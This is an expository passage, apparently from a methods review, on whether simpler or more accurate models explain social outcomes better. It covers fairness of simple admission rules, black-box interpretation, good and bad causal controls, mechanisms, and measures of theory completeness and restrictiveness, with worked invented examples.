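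Strevens would not defend the straight line either, because his procedure lets a researcher leave out only facts that made no difference, and the diploma did make a difference. The disagreement is about whether leaving things out always improves an explanation. Clarke, in *The Explanatory Virtue of Abstracting Away from Idiosyncratic and Messy Detail*, argues that philosophers only seem to agree that it does, because they have four different kinds of abstractness in mind and different reasons for valuing each. So a social scientist who drops a feature "for the sake of explanation" ought to be able to say which quality of the explanation improves and which gets worse.

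### When unlike applicants share a category

Simplifying a model can also affect who benefits from it. *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018) proved that, under certain conditions, a simple rule is both less accurate and less fair than some more complex rule. Yet many people expect a simple rule for admission, hiring or bail to be fairer than a complex one, since outsiders can inspect it.

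In their model, each applicant has a list of features x and belongs to an advantaged group A or a disadvantaged group D. A function f(x) gives the applicant's true merit, such as the chance of graduating. Merit depends only on the features, so two applicants with the same features are equally good whatever their group. Disadvantage means that the better a set of features is, the more heavily group A is represented among the people who have it:

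if f(x) > f(x′), then μ(x, A) / μ(x, D) > μ(x′, A) / μ(x′, D)

Here μ(x, A) is the share of all applicants who belong to group A and have features x. A simple rule groups applicants who match on some features, ignoring the rest, and assigns everyone in a group their average merit as a score. Dropping a feature or using a short decision tree produces such a rule. Kleinberg and Mullainathan judge a rule by its efficiency, which is the average merit of the people it admits, and its equity, which is the share of those people who come from group D.

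Their example is a college that stops reading application essays. Suppose, with invented numbers, that groups A and D each have 100 applicants. In group A, 60 write strong essays, compared with 30 in group D, whose schools have less money. Strong writers have a 90% chance of graduating, and weak writers have a 50% chance. The college has 100 places and breaks ties by lottery.

| Rule | Admitted from group D | Expected graduates |
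|---|---|---|
| Ignore essays | 50 | 68 |
| Admit group D's strong writers, then hold a lottery | 59 | 72 |
| Ignore essays but use group membership to predict graduation | 0 | 74 |
| Read every essay and ignore group membership | 36 | 86 |

A college that ignores the essays puts all 200 applicants in one category, so the 30 strong writers from group D can't show their ability. If the college identifies them and admits them first, it improves both efficiency and equity. The theorem states that for every simple rule that merges people of different merit, some other rule does at least as well on both measures however many places there are, and strictly better on both for some number of places. The proof involves moving some members of group D who are better than their category's average up the ranking, or some members of group A who are worse than it down. Most of the proof is spent showing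 that such a move always exists, and sometimes the move involves only a randomly chosen fraction of the applicants of one type.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan also proved that a simple rule that ignores group membership creates an incentive to take membership into account. A college that reads every essay learns nothing more from an applicant's group. If it stops reading the essays, group membership becomes a clue to what they contain, and a college that cares only about graduation rates will admit group A first. Kleinberg and Mullainathan see a parallel in a field experiment by Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr on laws that forbid employers to ask about criminal records. Racial gaps in callbacks grew after the laws took effect, and one interpretation is that employers without the records relied more on race.

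In the last row of the table, reading every essay gives the most graduates but admits fewer people from group D than ignoring essays does. The theorem guarantees only that some more complex rule beats the simple one on both counts, not that the most accurate rule does. The better rule may also have to use group membership, as it does in the table, and the law sometimes forbids that. Kleinberg and Mullainathan answer that "group" can mean a poor district or an under-resourced school, which colleges often consider openly.

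The theorem's definition of disadvantage also requires more than a lower average in group D. Kleinberg and Mullainathan construct a case in which group D has lower merit on average but higher merit among applicants who share the same value of one key feature, and a simple rule can't be improved on both counts. They also leave open whether the theorem extends to linear models, so it covers short decision trees but not the four-feature regression for grades or a scorecard that adds up points.

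Another of their examples bears more directly on explanation. Merit depends on three yes-or-no features, and an applicant is qualified if at least two are present. Each feature is present in 90% of group A and 10% of group D. If a model can use only one variable, the most accurate choice is group membership, since 97% of group A are qualified, compared with 91% of people who have a particular feature. The most accurate one-variable model therefore omits all three features that determine merit and uses group membership, which has no effect once those features are known. Group membership might still be an earlier cause, if it led to the differences in the features, but the model doesn't show those differences.

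### Accuracy first, interpretation afterwards

In 2001, Breiman proposed accuracy as a guide in place of simplicity. He reasoned that a model that predicts new cases badly is probably a poor imitation of the process that produced them, so conclusions drawn from its coefficients are doubtful, however clear they look. He therefore recommended that researchers first find the most accurate model available, even if it is a black box, and then investigate which patterns it captures.

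In one example, Breiman used 19 features of 155 hepatitis patients to predict who would survive. Logistic regression was wrong in about 17% of cases. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, was wrong in about 12%. To find out which features the forest relied on, Breiman scrambled the values of one feature at a time and measured how much the error grew. Two features stood out, but not the same two as in the regression. Either one alone carried most of the predictive information, so the test couldn't show which one mattered in the disease.

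Scrambling is one kind of post-hoc explanation. In her 2019 paper, Rudin objects to another kind, which fits a small, readable model to the black box's predictions. Such a model can't be completely faithful, because one that agreed with the black box on every case would make the black box unnecessary. If it agrees on 90% of cases, it misdescribes the other 10%, and a defendant can't know whether theirs is one of them.

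Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Reporters at the news organisation ProPublica approximated the secret formula with a regression and concluded that the score depended on race, even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replied that the formula is probably not linear in age, and that this alone could have produced the result.

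Suppose a score uses only age and gives 10 points to a 20-year-old and 4 points to anyone aged 30 or over. One group is half 20-year-olds and half 40-year-olds, so its average score is 7. Everyone in the other group is 30 and scores 4. Both groups have an average age of 30, so a regression that explains the score with a straight line for age and a term for group will give a 3-point effect for membership of the first group, even though the score doesn't use group. This explanation is misspecified because the score doesn't change with age in a straight line, and a simple model of the world can be misspecified in the same way.

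Rudin's objection has less force against methods in which researchers experiment on the black box directly. Dubova and colleagues mention ablation, in which researchers remove parts of a model and measure how its behaviour changes. This doesn't depend on a small model that imitates the large one. But even a perfect account of an accurate model explains only the model. For the pneumonia model described earlier, such an account would have correctly shown that the model treated asthma as a sign of low risk.

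### Starting with the detail

Breiman started with an accurate model and interpreted it later. Edmonds and Moss (2005), in *From KISS to KIDS*, recommend a similar order for agent-based simulations, in which many simulated people or households follow rules and respond to one another. The usual advice to modellers is KISS ("keep it simple, stupid"), which means starting with the simplest possible model and adding to it only when forced. Edmonds and Moss propose KIDS ("keep it descriptive, stupid"). The modeller starts with the most straightforward description of the case that the available evidence, including anecdotes and expert opinion, allows, and simplifies only when the model and the evidence justify it.

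Their example is a simulation of household water use in which social influence plays a part. A KISS modeller might start with households that respond only to price. If this model roughly matched total demand, nothing would force the modeller to ask whether neighbours copy one another, and the model would then mislead a water company planning a public appeal during a drought. A KIDS modeller who had heard from residents that they copied their neighbours would include copying from the start, and could later remove it to see whether the results changed.

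Dubova and colleagues describe a computer simulation of science that lends some support to this order. The simulated scientists had misspecified models of their world and improved them step by step through experiments. Some used their current model to choose the next experiment, aiming to confirm it, refute it or compare it with a rival. Others chose at random. In every setting, the random experiments led to more informative and predictive models. A wrong model harmed both the scientists' interpretation of their data and their choice of what data to collect.

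Training a complex model first and then simplifying it can also produce a better simple model than starting with a simple one. Dubova and colleagues report that in several studies, compressing a trained complex model into a small one lost little accuracy, while small models trained directly on the same data captured less of its structure.

The drawback is a period, perhaps a long one, in which nobody fully understands the model. Edmonds (2023) accepts this in *The inevitable “layering” of models to extend the reach of our understanding*. He questions the hope that every phenomenon has a "sweet spot" where a model is both simple enough to understand and good enough to be informative, and asks what researchers should do when only a model they don't completely understand is adequate. Achen would answer that they should not draw conclusions from it, and a descriptive simulation does contain a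 great deal to check. Every rule taken from an anecdote may be false, and a simulation with enough rules can reproduce the right total for the wrong reasons. A modeller also can't describe everything. Someone simulating a neighbourhood still has to decide whether to include landlords, and the instruction to be descriptive doesn't settle that.

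## The case that social theory should decide which features stay

Radford and Joseph want modellers to start from social theory when they choose features and return to it when they interpret the results, because modellers who choose features always assume something about how the outcome comes about. Someone who follows this approach would decide whether a model of a neighbourhood needs landlords by asking what researchers already know about renting and eviction.

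### Three questions about a fitted model

Radford and Joseph think that researchers who try to understand a complex model often run three questions together:

- What did the model learn, and how accurately?
- What is it about the social world that led the model to learn this?
- What can people learn about the world from the model?

The answers can differ in one of their examples, a model of who returns to prison. Suppose that 20% of former prisoners commit another offence in each of two neighbourhoods. Police catch half of the offenders in the heavily policed neighbourhood, so 10% of former prisoners there return to prison. They catch a quarter in the lightly policed one, so 5% return. A model with neighbourhood as a feature predicts both rates correctly, and anyone can see what it learned. But a reader who knows nothing about the policing will conclude that people in one neighbourhood are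 twice as likely to reoffend. Radford and Joseph argue that such a model needs features for the behaviour of police and courts as well as the person's own behaviour, and that a model without them can perform well and still be badly specified.

Radford and Joseph also warn against making up the explanation after seeing the output. A model always produces some numbers, and one model always performs best, so researchers can always find a story that appeals to common sense. Radford and Joseph call this folk theory, and the sociologist Duncan Watts has made a similar complaint about plausible stories.

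Supporters of this view would rather researchers worked out beforehand what to look for. Research on racial prejudice, for example, distinguishes reactions to skin tone from reactions to cultural cues such as dress, accent and hairstyle. Someone who suspects an image-recognition model of racial bias should test for these two kinds of bias separately, because they have different sources. A bias about skin tone may come from having too few dark-skinned people in the training images, while a bias about dress or hair may come from the attitudes of the people who produced the data.

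### Letting an algorithm prune the features

Modellers with thousands of features usually let an algorithm reduce the number. A common method, regularisation, penalises large coefficients, which shrinks those of weak predictors, in some versions to zero. Radford and Joseph find three faults in this approach.

When two features are correlated, such as parents' income and parents' education, the algorithm often keeps one and drops the other more or less arbitrarily, and it may keep a different one in another sample. The modeller then can't tell whether the dropped feature was irrelevant or carried the same information as the one that was kept. The modeller also decides when to stop pruning by a rule of thumb based on prediction error, which doesn't show how many features would make sense for the outcome. Finally, the method starts from the assumption that many features are needed. It may reduce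 10,000 features to 1,000, which looks like a great simplification even when the best model needs only 50.

Radford and Joseph propose that the researcher start by using theory to name a small set of features (a "bucket") that should account for much of the variation in the outcome. A model with only those features becomes the benchmark, and the researcher adds others only to see whether they improve on it. If regularisation later removes one of the bucket's features, the researcher knows to check whether a correlated feature has taken its place.

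As evidence, Radford and Joseph cite work by Sharad Goel and colleagues on how posts spread on Twitter, which found that a user's popularity alone very strongly predicted how widely others would share their post. They also note that knowing who the incumbent is makes most American elections predictable. These examples show that a few features can predict well, but they are weak evidence for theory, since most people could guess that popular users get shared more. And if modellers judge a bucket of features by how much variation it accounts for, they are once again choosing features by accuracy. Radford and Joseph make a stronger argument elsewhere in the paper, that modellers should specify the causal relations among features in advance.

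### Parents' income, education and earnings

An invented example shows why causal relations matter so much. Let P be the income of a person's parents, E the person's education and Y the person's earnings as an adult. All three are standardised, which means that they have an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, so a coefficient of 0.5 means that a rise of one standard deviation in one feature goes with a rise of half a standard deviation in the other. The world works like this:

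E = 0.5P + noise

Y = 0.3P + 0.6E + noise

The noise stands for everything else and is unrelated to the features. Parental income has a direct effect on earnings of 0.3, perhaps through family contacts. It also raises education by 0.5, and education raises earnings by 0.6, which adds an indirect effect of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The total effect of parental income is therefore 0.6.

A regression of earnings on parental income alone gives the correct coefficient, 0.60. A regression on education alone gives 0.75, although the true effect of education is 0.60. Parental income is a confounder, because better educated people tend to have richer parents, who would have raised their earnings anyway. This adds 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 to the coefficient.

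With both features in the model, the coefficient on education falls to the correct 0.60. The coefficient on parental income falls from 0.60 to 0.30, because education is a mediator between parental income and earnings, and holding it constant leaves only the direct effect. The 0.60 for parental income is also correct, but it measures the total effect, including the part that passes through education.

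Now add home ownership, H, which depends on what people earn and on whether their parents can help with the deposit:

H = 0.5Y + 0.5P + noise

In this example, home ownership is a consequence of earnings and so can't be a cause of them, but it is still an excellent predictor of them. The table shows the results each model would give in a very large sample.

| Features in the model | R² | Coefficient on parental income | Coefficient on education |
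|---|---|---|---|
| Parental income | 0.36 | 0.60 (total effect) | |
| Education | 0.56 | | 0.75 (too high) |
| Parental income, education | 0.63 | 0.30 (direct effect) | 0.60 (correct) |
| Parental income, home ownership | 0.64 | −0.11 (wrong) | |
| All three | 0.75 | −0.11 (wrong) | 0.41 (too low) |

Someone choosing between parental income and education for a single-feature model would pick education if they went by accuracy, and get the wrong coefficient. The most accurate of all five models is the last, in which every effect is wrong and having richer parents appears to reduce a person's earnings.

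The negative coefficient comes from comparing people with the same level of home ownership. If one had rich parents who paid the deposit and the other had poor parents who could not, the one with poor parents probably earned more, since they came to own as much without that help. In such comparisons, richer parents go with lower earnings, even though in this world parental income only helps.

So the features to keep depend on the causal question. A researcher who wants the total effect of parental income should leave out education and home ownership. To estimate the effect of education, the researcher should include parental income but not home ownership. The same model also gives the direct effect of parental income. Using all three features makes sense only for predicting the earnings of people whose home ownership is already known.

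### Good and bad controls

*A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) gives the general rule. The researcher draws a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, then chooses control features that block every misleading path between the supposed cause and the outcome without blocking any path through which the cause acts. The paper works through 18 small diagrams because the rule's results surprise many people who learned to add as many controls as possible.

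A consequence of the outcome is a bad control even if the cause affects it only through the outcome. Suppose parents never helped with deposits, and home ownership depended only on earnings, with a correlation of 0.8. Controlling for home ownership would still reduce the coefficient on parental income from 0.60 to 0.28.

Adding a mediator can also give misleading results when something unmeasured influences both the mediator and the outcome. Cinelli and colleagues describe a well-known puzzle in epidemiology. Babies of smokers die more often than babies of non-smokers, but among babies with a low birth weight the pattern reverses. A likely explanation is that low birth weight has other dangerous causes, such as birth defects and malnutrition. A small baby whose mother did not smoke must be small for one of these other reasons. The comparison among small babies is therefore between smoking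 and more dangerous causes, which makes smoking appear protective.

Restricting the sample has the same effect as controlling for the feature that defines it. Records suggest the average height of men in Britain and the United States fell during the nineteenth century, although childhood nutrition improved. Many of the records are of soldiers and prisoners, and if taller men had better opportunities than the army, a change in who enlisted could look like a change in height. This is a problem for Achen's advice to study one group closely. If some people leave evangelical churches because of their views on abortion, a sample of evangelicals is partly selected by the outcome the researcher wants to explain.

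Controlling for everything that happened before the supposed cause and nothing that happened after it can also mislead, as Cinelli and colleagues show. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether one person's civic engagement leads another person to become engaged, and looks only at pairs of friends. Altruistic people tend to be engaged and to befriend each other, so friends will resemble each other in engagement even if neither influences the other. Limiting the comparison to friends creates this misleading pattern, even though the friendships came before the engagement.

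Automatic methods don't protect against bad controls. Double machine learning is a popular family of methods for estimating the effect of one cause when there are many possible confounders. One version searches separately for features that predict the outcome and features that predict the supposed cause, then controls for everything it finds. Home ownership, the bad control in the invented example, has a correlation of 0.8 with both parental income and earnings, higher than any other correlation in the data, so this procedure would tend to select it.

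*Double Machine Learning and Automated Model Selection* (Hünermund, Louw and Caspi, 2021) tested the procedure on simulated data with 1,000 cases and 100 candidate features, ten of which mattered. When the ten were true confounders, the procedure found them reliably and did much better than a simpler search based only on the outcome. When the ten were like friendship in the last example, linked to both cause and outcome through unmeasured influences, the procedure selected them anyway and the simpler search did better. In real data on the gender wage gap, the estimate changed noticeably when Hünermund and colleagues included marital status among the candidate features. Marital status probably depends partly on women's decisions about work.

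More data wouldn't solve this problem. *Estimating Causal Effects with Double Machine Learning* (2024) explains that researchers can't directly test from the data whether they have missed an important confounder or included a bad control, so they have to defend both assumptions with theory and knowledge of the subject.

Kohler, Class and Sawert (2024), in *Control variable selection in applied quantitative sociology*, reviewed 95 papers from a leading European journal. They judged that 75% gave too little theoretical justification for their controls, and that 61% did not clearly define the quantity being estimated. In 59%, the researchers misinterpreted the coefficients of the controls. In the invented example, a researcher who includes parental income only as a control for education gets a coefficient of 0.30 on it, and may report that parental income matters half as much as education, when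 their total effects are equal. *On the Nuisance of Control Variables in Causal Regression Analysis* recommends not interpreting such coefficients, because even a valid control's coefficient usually mixes several causal processes.

### From a coefficient to a mechanism

A correct coefficient doesn't explain how the cause works. In the example, education is the mediator. Schools might teach skills that employers pay for, or employers might only use degrees to rank applicants. The coefficient could be 0.60 in either case. But if employers only rank people, giving everyone more education might not raise average earnings.

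Many social scientists therefore hold that an explanation has to describe a mechanism, an approach that Hedström and Ylikoski (2010) review in *Causal Mechanisms in the Social Sciences*. As Ylikoski notes in *Micro, Macro, and Mechanisms*, such an explanation always takes for granted some things that another field might explain. A sociologist, for instance, may leave psychologists to explain how people form intentions. Like Strevens, Ylikoski would leave out any detail that made no difference to the outcome.

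In *Social Mechanisms*, Ylikoski illustrates the approach with a scheme from the sociologist James Coleman. Suppose a government starts a job-training programme and youth unemployment falls. To show that the programme caused the fall, Coleman would want to know how it changed young people's beliefs or opportunities, how those changes affected what they did, and how their actions combined to produce a new unemployment rate. He thought social scientists knew least about this last step.

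A hypothetical town has 100 young people looking for work and 80 jobs. A programme trains 20 of them, and all 20 find work, as do 60 of the 80 who had no training. A regression on these young people would show that training raises the chance of a job from 75% to 100%. But training all 100 would still leave 20 unemployed, because the town would still have only 80 jobs. The regression leaves out the number of vacancies. That number is the same for everybody in the data, so it can't improve the predictions, and no search for accurate features would select it.

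The sociologist Peter Hedström has complained that researchers often cite theories only to justify including certain features from a dataset that someone else collected for another purpose. In such work, he wrote, "variables have replaced actors as the active subjects with causal powers". His complaint also applies to Radford and Joseph's buckets if a researcher uses theory only to name the features.

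Thinking about mechanisms can also give researchers a reason to keep a feature that seems redundant. In virtually every society and period with adequate data, people of lower social status die younger, although the diseases that kill people have changed greatly over the past hundred years. Ylikoski describes a proposal by Jeremy Freese and Karen Lutfey that a general process keeps creating new mechanisms linking status to mortality. People with more money and education are better placed to benefit from each new treatment or piece of medical advice. If a model of deaths in one decade included smoking and access to current treatments, it might predict just as well without social status. A researcher who dropped status for that reason would lose the feature most likely to remain useful when the diseases and treatments changed.

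But a supposed mechanism can be just a label. Ylikoski points out that "cumulative advantage", for instance, names a kind of outcome that many different processes could produce. *Deconstructing Explanation by Mechanism* mentions a review that found 24 definitions of the word "mechanism", though it adds that they share some assumptions. Ylikoski considers such labelling a more serious problem than the number of definitions. He also warns that researchers often have too little evidence to choose among several possible mechanisms, and that a good story can make people forget to test whether the mechanism exists.

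### Race and sex as features

A causal diagram treats each feature as something that could change while the rest stayed the same. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) argues that race and sex are not separable in this way.

One of their main examples is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but the gap vanished when researchers compared men and women who applied to the same department. Women applied more often to departments with many applicants for each place. For example, if some departments accepted 60% of applicants and the others 20%, and 60% of the men but 37.5% of the women applied to the easier ones, the overall rates would be 44% for men and 35% for women.

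The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causal diagrams, draws one arrow from sex to admission and another path from sex through choice of department to admission. On his reading, the direct arrow represents discrimination, and a researcher can isolate it by holding the department constant. This assumes modularity, which means that someone could in principle change one causal relation in the diagram without disturbing the others. Under this assumption, women's choice of department could change without altering what sex means or its direct effect on admission.

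Hu and Kohler-Hausmann illustrate their objection with religion. A diagram might have arrows from "Catholic" to attending Sunday Mass and to believing that the Pope is infallible. Modularity implies that if all Catholics went to synagogue on Saturdays instead of Sunday Mass, "Catholic" would keep its meaning and its other effects. They reject this because they think such practices are part of what Catholicism is. They call this relation constitutive rather than causal. Similarly, two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom constitute a water molecule, and removing one hydrogen atom leaves a different substance with different effects.

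In the same way, they argue, part of what it means to be a man or a woman in this society is that more men than women apply to study mathematics and that people associate mathematics with men. They compare sex to earlobe shape. An admissions officer who turned away people with attached earlobes would be acting irrationally and perhaps unkindly, but nobody would think society needed special laws about earlobes. Such laws would start to make sense if schools and families began to steer people with attached earlobes away from mathematics, and employers treated them accordingly. Discrimination by sex is morally important because of such a wider pattern, which a researcher removes by holding choice of department constant.

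A researcher who regresses earnings on race, controlling for family income and neighbourhood, may describe the coefficient on race as the effect of race itself. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would reply that the unequal distribution of income and neighbourhoods is part of what race is in the United States, so the regression describes a world in which race would mean something else. On this view, the single column for race in a dataset stands for many social relations, and a model that includes it is more complex than its short list of features suggests.

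Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that researchers can vary one characteristic of an individual. An experimenter can, for example, tell an employer that a candidate is Catholic but never goes to Mass, and see what the employer does. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny only that the result isolates the effect of being Catholic from everything that makes up Catholicism. They give no test for which characteristics are constitutive of a category, and leave open whether papal infallibility is part of Catholicism. Two theorists could look at the same admissions records and still disagree about whether sex influences choice of department or such choices are part of what sex is.

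Some researchers don't accept that the argument defeats causal diagrams. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) identifies the argument's key assumption, that race can be a cause in a causal model only if its effects are modular, and notes that other researchers have defended causal models of discrimination. Ylikoski finds the same mixture of causal and constitutive relations in Coleman's scheme. A law allowing same-sex marriage gives couples a new legal option, but it would be odd to say that the law causes the option, since having the option is partly what the law consists of. He concludes that causal diagrams can't represent every part of a social mechanism, but still recommends them for the parts they can.

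### When theories conflict

Social theories disagree with one another, so a researcher who relies on one may build its mistakes into the model. Suppose someone objects to the earlier account of earnings and says that it ignores ability, A, which the survey did not measure and which is unrelated to parental income:

E = 0.5P + 0.5A + noise

Y = 0.4P + 0.4E + 0.3A + noise

These equations produce exactly the same correlations among parental income, education and earnings as the original ones, so no regression on those three features can show which theory is right. But the effect of education falls from 0.60 to 0.40, and the direct effect of parental income rises from 0.30 to 0.40.

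Radford and Joseph recommend using several competing theories at every stage, because the disagreements show which technical choices matter most. Here, the two theories agree that the total effect of parental income is 0.60, so a researcher can report that figure without choosing between them. For effects on which theories disagree, Cinelli and colleagues suggest sensitivity analysis, in which the researcher assumes a plausible range for the unmeasured influence and calculates the effect across that range. If the effect of ability on earnings is between 0 and 0.3, and ability affects education as in the equations above, then the effect of education is between 0.60 and 0.40. Reporting this range with the assumption behind it is easier to defend than reporting a single number.

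Data can sometimes refute a diagram. Suppose a theory says that parental income affects earnings only through education, and that nothing unmeasured affects both education and earnings. The correlation between parental income and earnings should then be 0.5 × 0.75, or about 0.38. In the example it is 0.60, so the theory is wrong. Hünermund and colleagues describe this kind of test, which uses the arrows that a diagram leaves out. A diagram with fewer arrows rules out more, which is parsimony by constraints applied to a theory. No set of correlations can conflict with a diagram that has an arrow between every pair of features.

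Theory may call for many features. A researcher who wants to estimate the effect of education may have to control for parental income, ability, region and the quality of local schools, and will find few of these well measured in any one survey. Hünermund and colleagues hold that each control needs its own argument from knowledge of the subject, which in practice pushes researchers towards small models because nobody can supply a thousand such arguments. Achen's limit of three features rests on a similar point about how much one person can check. But a confounder left out because its role was too hard to defend still distorts the estimate.

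## The case for using complex models to test simple theories

A researcher who has chosen a few features on theoretical grounds can still combine them wrongly, and the fit of the resulting model doesn't show whether a better combination exists. Shmueli and others suggest checking this by fitting a complex model to the same features. They use the complex model to estimate how much of the outcome can be predicted from those features, and the simple one to explain it. A large gap in accuracy between the two suggests that the theory is missing something. Nobody has to understand the complex model, because it is only a benchmark.

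### How complete a theory is

A held-out R² of 0.5 can be excellent or disappointing, depending on how much of the outcome the features could predict at all. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, therefore proposed to measure the fraction of the predictable variation that a theory captures, which they call its completeness:

completeness = (E_naive − E_theory) / (E_naive − E_best)

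Each E is an average error on held-out cases. E_naive is the error of a crude rule, such as guessing at random, and E_theory is the error of the fitted theory. E_best is the irreducible error, the lowest any model could reach with the same features. A theory scores 0 if it does no better than the crude rule and 1 if no model with those features could beat it.

Fudenberg and colleagues illustrate the measure with two yes-or-no features, which could stand for job loss and illness among tenants. Suppose a theory holds that the two problems raise the risk of eviction by the same amount. In two cities, landlords evict every tenant who has both problems and no tenant who has neither. In the first city, they evict half of the tenants who have only one problem, whichever it is. In the second, they evict 10% of those with only an illness and 90% of those with only a job loss. The four groups of tenants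 are the same size.

In both cities, the fitted theory predicts a 50% risk for tenants with one problem, and its average squared error is 0.125. Guessing 50% for everybody gives an error of 0.25, so R² is 0.5 in each city. No model could do better in the first city, but in the second, a model with separate weights for job loss and illness has an error of only 0.045. The theory's completeness is therefore 1 in the first city and (0.25 − 0.125) / (0.25 − 0.045), or 0.61, in the second.

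In practice, researchers don't know the lowest achievable error and have to estimate it. Fudenberg and colleagues used a lookup table, which contains no theory. For each combination of features, the table gives the average or most common outcome in the training cases. This works only if each combination occurs many times, so they used laboratory experiments. In one, 179 students in Zurich each stated the smallest sure payment they would prefer to each of 50 lotteries. The table needed only 50 rows, with up to 179 answers for each.

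They tested an established theory in each of three areas:

- Cumulative prospect theory, by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, predicts how people value lotteries. Its equations allow people to give small chances too much weight and large chances too little.
- A theory of first moves in unfamiliar games assumes that players differ in how many steps ahead they reason. In these data, it amounted to predicting the action that pays best on average against an opponent who chooses at random.
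- A theory of how people imitate coin flips assumes that they expect runs of heads or tails to reverse. The task was to predict the eighth flip in a made-up sequence from the first seven.

| Behaviour | Naive error | Theory's error | Lowest achievable error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valuing lotteries | 103.81 | 68.43 | 65.58 | 92% |
| Games with no plainly inferior action | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 68% |
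| Games with a much better joint outcome that the theory misses | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 68% |
| Games in which one action clearly pays best against random play | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 97% |
| Imitating coin flips | 0.25 | 0.2492 | 0.2441 | 14% |

The errors for games are shares of wrong predictions, and the others are squared errors. Prospect theory's error is large mostly because students valued the same lottery differently, which no model given only the prizes and probabilities can predict. The coin-flip theory reduces the naive error by only 0.0008, but this is 14% of the reduction any model could achieve, because people imitate a fair coin fairly well and so leave little error to remove.

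Judging by the scores, further work would improve the coin-flip theory more than prospect theory. A new equation for these lotteries could hardly improve on prospect theory without new features, whereas the coin-flip theory has missed most of the pattern. Part of what it missed may be the effect of the number of heads. In an earlier version of the research, *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019), a lookup table that used only the number of heads among the first seven flips captured 59% of the predictable variation, about four times as much as the theory.

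### Whether the theory could have fitted anything

Prospect theory's 92% is impressive only if the theory could have failed. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, in *How Flexible Is That Functional Form?*, test this with made-up data. They generate many datasets at random, fit the theory to each one, and compare its errors with those of a naive rule:

restrictiveness = theory's average error on made-up data / naive rule's average error on the same data

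Restrictiveness is a numerical measure of parsimony by constraints. A theory that fits every made-up dataset perfectly scores 0, and one that fits them no better than the naive rule scores 1. Boué's one-parameter curve would score about 0 because it can reproduce any list of numbers.

An older measure, from the economist Reinhard Selten, is the share of possible datasets that a theory fits exactly. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang show why near misses should count too. Suppose a dataset consists of two average grades, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, for children whose mothers have a diploma and children whose mothers don't. One theory allows any pair in which the diploma group does better. Another divides all possible pairs into the squares of a fine chessboard and allows only the black squares. Each theory fits half of the possible datasets exactly, so the two are equally restrictive by Selten's measure.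 But every white square is next to a black one, so every possible pair is close to one that the chessboard theory allows. Its restrictiveness is about 0.02, compared with 0.30 for the theory about diplomas.

To test prospect theory, the researchers used the 25 Zurich lotteries in which people could only gain. They generated 1,000 sets of random valuations, keeping only those in which each value lay between the lottery's two prizes and a plainly better lottery was worth more. The theory was 95% complete on these lotteries, but its restrictiveness was only 0.28, so it could have fitted most sensible patterns of behaviour fairly well despite having just three adjustable parameters. A rival theory, in which people dislike disappointing outcomes, was more restrictive at 0.47 but only 27% complete.

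The two measures can also show whether a single parameter is worth having. Prospect theory replaces a probability p with a weight:

w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

The parameter γ controls how strongly the curve bends, and δ raises or lowers the whole curve. If δ is 1 and γ is 0.5, a 5% chance counts as about 19% and a 95% chance as about 81%. Adding γ greatly improved completeness and made the theory only slightly more flexible, whereas adding δ improved completeness only slightly and made the theory much more flexible. A version with γ alone was both more complete and more restrictive than a version with δ and the parameter that governs the value of money. Counting parameters would also have favoured the one-parameter version here, but it wouldn't have shown which parameter to keep.

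A theory's restrictiveness depends on the experiment. Prospect theory's restrictiveness was 0.57 on a set of lotteries with three possible outcomes and 0.83 on a set with six, so good predictions on the second set would be stronger evidence for the theory. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang prefer restrictive theories partly because a flexible theory may fit details of one dataset that don't carry over to another. They cite a comparison on similar lottery data in which black-box models transferred to new settings less well than economic models.

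They also applied the measures outside the laboratory, to 43 Indian villages where a microfinance organisation had told local leaders about its loans. The outcome was the share of other households that took part. A four-parameter model of how news spreads through the village's social network had a restrictiveness of 0.93 but a completeness of only 7%. A linear regression with no mechanism and a single feature, the leaders' average position in the network, did better on both measures, with a restrictiveness of 0.98 and a completeness of 26%. The mechanism in the four-parameter model, at least in this form, captured little of the variation between villages. The completeness scores are less informative here than in the lottery experiment because each village is unique. A lookup table therefore can't separate chance from pattern, and the calculation treats all the variation between villages as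 predictable.

Recent work extends both measures. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) scores a theory on the whole spread of predictions it makes before fitting, so the theory loses credit if many of its possible settings fit badly. *Could It Have Fit Anything?* (2026) measures the restrictiveness of language models that choose the equation themselves. With 100 made-up lottery values to fit, an AI agent chose an equation from prospect theory's family only 10% of the time, and more often built a freer formula or used a general statistical method. On real data, it chose an equation from that family every time. Publishing only that final equation would make the search look much less flexible than it was.

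### Correcting a theory of moral choices

Completeness measures how much a theory misses, but a researcher who wants to improve it also needs to know where it goes wrong. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, propose a procedure for this:

1. Fit a flexible model, such as a neural network, to a very large dataset.
2. Fit a simple theory to the same data.
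3. List the cases on which the predictions of the two models differ most.
4. Work out what these cases have in common, and add it to the theory as a feature.
5. Repeat until the theory predicts about as well as the flexible model.
6. Test the new features in fresh experiments.

Researchers have long improved theories by studying their largest errors. The new element is that Agrawal and colleagues compare the theory with the flexible model's predictions and not with the data themselves. If f is the true pattern, g is the theory's prediction and y is the observed outcome, then:

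average of (y − g)² = average of (f − g)² + variance of the noise

In a very large dataset, the cases where the observed outcome differs most from the theory's prediction are mostly those with extreme noise. A network trained on millions of similar cases averages out much of this noise, so the gap between its prediction and the theory's is a better guide to the theory's real mistakes. This holds only if the network's own errors are small enough compared with the noise, which nobody can check directly. Agrawal and colleagues assumed they were small enough once the network predicted better than the theory.

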